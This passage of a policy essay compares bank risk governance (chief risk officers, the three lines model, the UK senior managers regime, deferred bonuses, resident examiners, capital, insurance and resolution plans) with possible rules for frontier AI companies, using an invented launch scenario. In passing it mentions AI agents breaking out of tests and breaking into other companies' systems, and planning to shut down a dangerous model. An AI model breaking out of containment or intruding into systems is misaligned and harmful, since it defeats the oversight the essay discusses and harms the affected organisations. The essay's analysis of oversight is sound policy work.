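The three sociologists offer two explanations. First, the new officers tried to earn the highest return for a given amount of risk, and saw derivatives as a way to do this. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says the officers reduced the bank's safety margins and raised risk to the limit of what was allowed. Second, managers on the trading desks policed themselves less once risk was someone else's job.

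The bias from banks' own choices affects this study too, because a bank that planned to expand in derivatives would have had good reason to appoint a risk officer first. Holding derivatives is also not the same as losing money on them. Still, the first explanation fits what risk officers are supposed to do. Stulz argues in *Governance, Risk Management, and Risktaking in Banks* that risk management in a well-run bank should aim for the amount of risk that is best for shareholders within the law, rather than for less risk overall. It should do this by measuring the bank's risks and removing those that bring no reward.

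### Three banks that had the right posts

Inquiries into individual failures can show what the statistics miss, such as who knew about a problem and what they did. But they have their own bias, because losses that risk officers prevent don't lead to inquiries.

In 2012, a JPMorgan trading unit in London lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that the unit had exceeded its value-at-risk limit in January 2012, while a new formula for calculating value-at-risk was awaiting approval. An employee of the unit had built the formula. JPMorgan had independent reviewers, but they were assessing the formula when the unit most needed a lower figure. The unit pressed for a quick decision, and the task force found some evidence that the reviewers hurried and overlooked flaws as a result. The new formula roughly halved the reported risk and put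 the unit back within its limit. It ran partly on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one of them divided by a sum instead of an average.

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos, an investment firm that managed one family's money, could not cover its losses on a few concentrated bets. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for the bank's board. It found no fraud, and found that the bank's systems had shown Archegos repeatedly exceeding its limits. Staff had raised concerns, but managers in both the business and the risk department failed to act on them firmly. A committee responsible for risky clients discussed Archegos in September 2020 and did not return to it until March 2021. That month, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion while Archegos was ignoring the bank's proposal for stricter collateral terms. The bank never set a date by which Archegos's risk had to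 be reduced, and breach reports are of little use without such a deadline.

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and it failed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published in April 2023, criticised the bank's directors and managers, but also found that supervisors had been too slow to make the bank fix the many weaknesses they had identified. When the bank failed, 31 of their findings were still open.

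The vacancy was probably not the main cause of the collapse, because the bank had bought most of the bonds before its chief risk officer left and had exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk from time to time since 2017. A successor appointed in May 2022 would have inherited most of the problem. The vacancy does suggest that neither the board nor the supervisors treated the post as essential.

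### The case against the three lines

All three banks divided risk work among the business, a risk department and internal audit. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a British inquiry by members of both houses of parliament, had already criticised this three-line arrangement in *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), concluding that it had given banks a false sense of security. It found that responsibilities were blurred, that risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the revenue, and that much of the work had become box-ticking. It recommended making named senior managers personally accountable.

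Two years later, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto described similar weaknesses in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, a paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which trains bank supervisors. Banks paid the first line to take risks, the second line often lacked independence or expertise, and internal auditors sometimes misjudged which risks to examine. The paper proposed treating external auditors and supervisors as a fourth line that would regularly exchange information with internal audit. This could help when each group knows something the others don't. It would have helped less at Silicon Valley Bank, because supervisors there knew about many of the problems but moved slowly.

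Defenders of the model usually argue that these failures happened because risk staff lacked authority, and that the division of work itself is sound. *The three lines of defence*, an editorial in the trade publication Risk.net, takes roughly this position. It accepts that the business can turn risk managers into "pushovers" because it is the source of profit and power. But it notes that few people question the need for independent risk management and audit, and says these matter more than the organisation chart. It also warns that regulators who prescribe the chart in too much detail encourage banks to put style over substance. The committee chairs' remarks about compulsory tasks give that warning some support.

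This defence is plausible, and it fits the evidence that the risk officer's position mattered more than the existence of the post. By 2008 every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so the title alone cannot explain why some did better than others. But anyone can defend the model after a failure by saying that the risk officer must have lacked authority. For authority to be a real explanation, outsiders must be able to measure it before losses occur. The risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's is one possible measure, but it performed only moderately well. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, relative pay no longer predicted tail risk by itself, although the full index did.

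### What carries over to AI companies

The lessons about incentives carry over best because they concern people in organisations, whatever those organisations sell. A team that wants to launch a model has the same reason to prefer a lenient test as JPMorgan's traders had to prefer a lenient formula. In either industry, an objection can wait six months for a committee. The experience with Dodd-Frank is also relevant because the Code's standard arrangement relies heavily on posts and committees. A regulator that checks only whether these posts and committees exist may learn very little about the company's risks.

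The benefits measured at banks do not carry over to AI companies. Tail risk and share returns measure shareholders' losses, which are a reasonable guide to how close a bank is to failing. An AI company's share price might not reflect a danger to people outside the company until the harm had happened. A risk officer who served shareholders well, in Stulz's sense, could make the public less safe by helping the company get its models just under the threshold for each risk tier. Pernell and her colleagues describe similar behaviour at banks.

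These studies would also be very hard to repeat for AI. Balasubramanyan and colleagues had 980 yearly observations of banks, with share prices for every trading day, and still could not measure the effect of a chief risk officer with any confidence. Ten AI companies would produce 100 yearly observations in a decade, probably with no catastrophe among them. Researchers could study smaller failures, such as agents breaking out of tests, but a company that is good at preventing those is not necessarily good at preventing a biological attack.

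Banks at least have frequent small losses and a large crisis every decade or two to learn from. But the banks that did worst in the 1998 crisis did not improve their risk management more than others did. Aebi and colleagues also found in their larger sample that banks with poor returns in 1998 tended to have poor returns again in 2007 and 2008. If banks learned so little from losing their own money, it would be unwise to rely on AI companies to strengthen their governance after a first serious incident, especially when most of the damage might fall on other people.

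## Which bank rules have no counterpart for AI companies, and should they?

Creating a risk officer's post did little by itself to make banks safer, but regulators can also influence how bankers behave by holding senior managers personally responsible, delaying and recovering bonuses, stationing examiners inside banks, and making owners put in enough money to cover large losses. Neither the Code nor the American laws on advanced AI contain a close equivalent of any of these measures.

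### Personal accountability

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016. The parliamentary inquiry that criticised the three lines model had also complained that senior bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Two regulators run the regime. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat customers and markets.

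A bank that wants to appoint a chief executive, chief risk officer or other senior manager must judge the candidate suitable and then ask the regulators for approval. It writes a statement of that person's responsibilities and a map that shows how the managers' responsibilities fit together. Once in post, the manager must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business he or she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule there, the regulators can punish the manager only if they prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps.

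In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB bank, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and the system failed, leaving many unable to use their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised its main supplier properly. A regulator could similarly ask whether an AI executive had taken reasonable steps when launching a model.

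There is only weak evidence that the regime changes behaviour. In the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), 94% of the senior managers who responded said it had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA advised caution because firms were answering their own regulator. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered fewer than 10% of about 1,500 institutions. In a separate survey of bank employees, the share who believed their leaders took responsibility rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019, though other changes at the banks could explain this.

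The FCA rarely penalises senior managers. According to City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*, the FCA had opened 68 investigations since 2017 and closed 35, but only two people had received final notices. In reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA listed 30 cases against senior managers that it had closed since January 2022. Two ended in a fine or public censure, and the other 28 ended in no formal action. The FCA can also restrict a senior manager's approval without consent, but its *Enforcement data* show that it did not do so in either of the two years to March 2026.

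These figures could mean that managers are behaving well or that regulators struggle to prove they are not. They also exclude what happens before an appointment. By 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, but in one year firms submitted 1,360 applications and withdrew 98. Some of the withdrawn candidates had presumably learned that they would fail.

In October 2026, UK regulators proposed cutting the regime back. Firms must now certify every year that about 139,000 people below the top level are fit for their jobs. The proposal would end this requirement and let firms merely notify the regulators of some senior appointments. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) lists the head of internal audit and the chairs of the risk and audit committees among the posts affected, but not the chief risk officer. Managers in the notified posts would still have to take reasonable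 steps.

Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the FCA expects the SM&CR's yearly cost of £434.5 million to fall by about 53%. Firms would still have to keep their statements of responsibilities up to date but would no longer submit each revision. The regulators accept that a lighter burden may increase risk, according to National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear the changes could lead to unsuitable appointments. Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) reports that the changes depend on a bill before Parliament and would take effect in the second half of 2027.

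### A statement for a head of research

At the invented laboratory with the disputed launch, the head of research might have a statement like this:

| Subject | Statement |
|---|---|
| Answers for | The risks of every model in training, testing or internal use, including what its agents do outside the company |
| Period | From the start of training until the head of product accepts the model in writing |
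| Must provide | Enough staff, time and computing power for tests of dangerous capabilities |
| May delegate | Biological tests to the biology lead, but remains responsible for choosing a competent person and checking the work |
| Must report | Any unresolved safety objection to the chief risk officer and the risk committee within two working days; any break-in by an agent to the security team at once |
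| Must record | The reasons for the length of each test, any objections, and the replies |
| Does not answer for | The release decision, or the chief risk officer's independent monitoring |

Suppose a regulator later investigated the two-day pathogen test. If the head of research had asked the biology lead whether two days were enough, provided the computing time he requested and recorded his reasons, she would have a good defence even if the test proved misleading. She would not have a good defence if she had cut the test from ten days to two to protect the launch date. The written handover would also show whether she or the head of product was responsible for the test.

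Personal accountability is attractive because shareholders bear a company's fine, while the executive who took the risk may already have left with a bonus. But it could make good scientists refuse the job, or encourage managers to avoid putting their doubts in writing. A regulator would also find it hard to decide which steps are reasonable when experts disagree about how to test a model.

That last problem is limited, because many failures involve ordinary management, such as leaving the filter's alerts unread. Approval of appointments would be harder to copy, because a bank needs a licence to operate, which gives its regulator influence over who runs it, whereas an AI company generally needs no licence to develop a model. A government could therefore begin with statements of responsibilities, a duty to take reasonable steps, and notification of appointments. The British experience gives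 little reason to certify thousands of more junior staff.

### Pay that arrives late

Bank regulators in the UK and the EU require banks to hold back part of the bonuses of people who can take large risks. Suppose a trader earns a bonus of $1 million. The bank pays $400,000 at once and the rest in four yearly instalments of $150,000. If it discovers after two instalments that she hid losses, it can cancel the remaining $300,000, a step called malus. Clawback, which means recovering any of the $700,000 already paid, is harder because she may have spent the money or may fight the claim in court.

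Banks do use their powers to cut variable pay. The PRA counted nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led firms to do so. It could not confirm that the accountability regime had made the cuts larger or more frequent, and the count doesn't show whether the threat of a cut made anyone more careful.

Employees of AI companies often receive much of their pay in shares, which they earn over several years. That already gives them a reason to care about the company's future, but not necessarily about public safety. Large shareholdings did not prevent the collapse of Bear Stearns, an American investment bank, in 2008. Its former chief executive, James Cayne, sold his shares, worth about $1 billion the year before, for about $61 million.

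The incentive is weaker still when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Suppose the head of research holds shares worth $20 million, and launching on time would raise their value by 10%, or $2 million, but carries a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would make them worthless. Her expected loss from the catastrophe is about $22,000, roughly a hundredth of her gain. Delaying her pay would do little to change this, because the company cannot take away more than everything she owns.

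A penalty for misconduct could work better, because the company could impose it without waiting for a catastrophe. If she would forfeit $4 million in shares for hiding a safety objection, and had a 50% chance of being caught, her expected loss would equal her gain from the launch. An AI version of the bank rules could let the independent directors cancel some shares for several years after a launch, as a penalty for concealment or a deliberate breach of the framework. The company would also have to apply the penalty to shares that employees had already sold. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares, although the company was not listed.

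One objection is that researchers would move to a competitor that paid them sooner, so the rule would have to cover all leading developers. A more serious objection is that companies can misuse the power to take shares away. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew the threat and said it had never carried it out. Any clawback rule should therefore protect people who raise concerns or promptly report their own mistakes.

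### Examiners inside the company

American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. The examiners read internal risk reports, question managers and track problems from month to month. They can press a bank to correct a weakness before it causes a loss or breaks a specific rule, although the rule that took effect in November 2026 limits when they may formally demand this.

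Three economists who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, found evidence that closer supervision helps. They compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more of their supervisors' time, with similar banks in districts with bigger competitors. The banks that received more attention had less risky loans and more stable results, without lower growth or profits. The study measured supervisors' hours, so it does not establish how much of the benefit depends on supervisors being based inside the bank.

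Working inside a bank can also make examiners too sympathetic to it. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. He reported that staff deferred to the banks and that some of their colleagues saw signs of capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they regulate. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a different problem. They found many of the bank's weaknesses but were slow to insist that it fix them.

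In the disputed launch, an examiner could have learned about the two-day test while it was running, whereas the AI Office would normally see only the result, in the Model Report. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed could also notice the problem, but they depend on the company's invitation, while an examiner would have a legal right to stay.

An agency that wanted to do this would need:

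- the right to see documents, test results and meetings without first suspecting a violation;
- the power to order a further test or a short delay, under published criteria and with a quick appeal;
- secure rooms and background checks to prevent leaks;
- specialists in AI, security and biology to support the resident examiners;
- regular rotation between companies, and a waiting period before an examiner may work for one of them.

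Placing eight examiners at each of six companies and 30 specialists at headquarters would require 78 people. At $400,000 each, they would cost about $31 million a year, or $5.2 million per company, which the leading developers could easily afford. Recruiting them would be much harder, because they could earn far more at the companies they examined. The AI Office was adding only 38 people for all its work when its powers took effect.

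The power to act before a company breaks a rule can also be used arbitrarily. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, the United States already has some of a bank supervisor's power, but without the published standards that would let a company predict or challenge a decision. A good first step would be a small team based inside each company that can see everything but can order only further tests. It would learn how these companies work before a legislature decided whether to give it more power.

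### Capital, insurance and shutdown plans

A bank's capital is mainly the money its owners have at stake. Suppose a bank lends $100 billion, using $92 billion from depositors and other creditors and $8 billion from its owners. If it loses $5 billion, the owners bear the whole loss and the bank can still repay everyone else. If it loses $10 billion, it is $2 billion short of what it owes. Regulators set a minimum for capital and raise it for riskier loans, so owners bear more of the losses from the risks they choose.

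Capital seems better at limiting the damage from a crisis than at preventing one. The economists Òscar Jordà, Björn Richter, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor studied 17 advanced economies from 1870 onwards and found that countries whose banks had more capital were no less likely to have a financial crisis, but recovered faster when they had one.

Large banks must also plan for their own failure. A resolution plan explains how the authorities could close or restructure the bank while payments and other essential services continued. Governments may not follow the plan. Switzerland had one for Credit Suisse but instead arranged its takeover by UBS in 2023.

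A capital rule would not protect the public at an AI company in the same way as at a bank. When a bank's loans fail, the loss is financial, and the owners' money can replace it in full. If a model helped someone kill 10,000 people, even full compensation would not undo the deaths. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, which puts this harm at roughly $130 billion. A reserve of $10 billion would cover less than 8% of that.

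Making companies liable for such harm has a similar limit. A company worth $50 billion can lose no more than $50 billion, so its owners have reason to prevent only about 38% of the $130 billion loss. Victims might also struggle to prove that the model made the difference. Mandatory insurance would bring in more money and a second party with an interest in safety, since an insurer can inspect a company and charge it more if its controls are poor. Nuclear power is a precedent. The operator of a large American reactor must buy $500 million of cover, and all the operators share the cost of a worse accident up to a total of about $16 billion. In return, the law limits their liability.

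Without loss records for AI-assisted mass attacks, insurers would probably exclude them from coverage, cap payments or guess at a price. They could price the risk of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems much better, since these incidents are more frequent and the repair costs are easier to measure. A lower premium for companies that detect such break-ins within a day would reward the monitoring that OpenAI lacked in the Medicare case.

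Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked at the White House science office, has proposed using liability differently. Under his plan, as described in *Liability for Misuse of Models*, the government would license private organisations to set voluntary safety standards, and developers that followed them would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. This would reward good governance before any harm occurred and draw on expertise that governments lack. But the organisations would compete for developers' business, so the most lenient might attract the most clients, and victims would lose a claim if the standard proved too weak. The plan would depend on a government willing to withdraw licences.

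Resolution planning is easier to adapt. A bank's plan keeps essential services running, while an AI company also needs to be able to stop them. Its plan should name who can shut down a model at night or over a weekend, how quickly every copy would stop, and how hospitals and other customers that rely on the model would cope. It should also cover bankruptcy. A company that could no longer pay its security staff would still possess a dangerous model, and its creditors would want to sell it to the highest bidder. The plan could set aside enough money to guard the model for six months and require the government's consent to a sale. None of this would help once a company had released a model's parameters for anyone to download, so the company would have to consider this loss of control before release.

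### Which companies should the rules cover?

All four tools apply to a company or its managers rather than to a single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that rules for advanced AI should generally work this way. As an example, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

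Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug makers. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after producing it, so regulators can concentrate on the product. A bank's products, however, can suddenly become risky if its internal processes fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks. A thief might steal the secret of a new training method, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or the company might quietly abolish an internal governance body. A rule that covered only each model's properties would not address any of these risks.

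They also doubt that training computation will remain a good way to decide which models need regulation. OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024, outperformed many larger models at mathematics and programming, although it probably used far less computation than the American thresholds. Models can also improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, and the training total does not include that computation. Caputo (2025) warns of serious consequences for rules that assume progress will keep coming from larger initial training runs.

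The American state laws already combine the two approaches by setting thresholds for both computing and revenue. A spending test would also cover a start-up with huge costs and few sales. A company might try to avoid the test by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but banking regulators already treat firms under common control as one, and the split would be obvious because so few companies work at this level.

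Ball and Ramakrishnan take another objection more seriously. If dangerous capabilities become cheap to develop, small companies that no spending test covers could build models that have them, and they admit that they have no very good answer to this. In that case, their approach would still be needed for the largest developers, but it would not be enough. A government could apply a few basic duties, such as security and incident reporting, to any company whose model showed a severe capability.

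A high threshold would spare most start-ups, but among the companies above it, the smaller ones would still spend a larger share of their budgets on compliance. A yearly cost of $50 million, for example, would take 5% of a $1 billion research budget but only 0.25% of a $20 billion one. The largest developers might welcome rules that kept smaller rivals out. Requirements for examiners and insurance should therefore depend on how dangerous a company's work is, while a statement of responsibilities costs little for a company of any size. The British reforms offer a warning about certification, which accounts for £133 million of the expected yearly savings, the largest single item. Many firms told the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) consultation that they saw no clear benefit from it.

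A regulator that covered only five or ten companies could concentrate its few experts on them, which Ball and Ramakrishnan count as an advantage. The risk of capture would also increase, because those companies would be the regulator's main source of information and the most likely future employers of its staff. Outside researchers with access to some of the same evidence could make it harder for the regulator to adopt the companies' view unnoticed.

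Examiners would also need a standard to enforce. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is true of the American state laws but too broad for Europe, given Article 55. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a minimum that the bank did not choose. An AI examiner who thought a company's two-day test was too short would need a similar outside standard, or at least the authority to reject the company's own standard.
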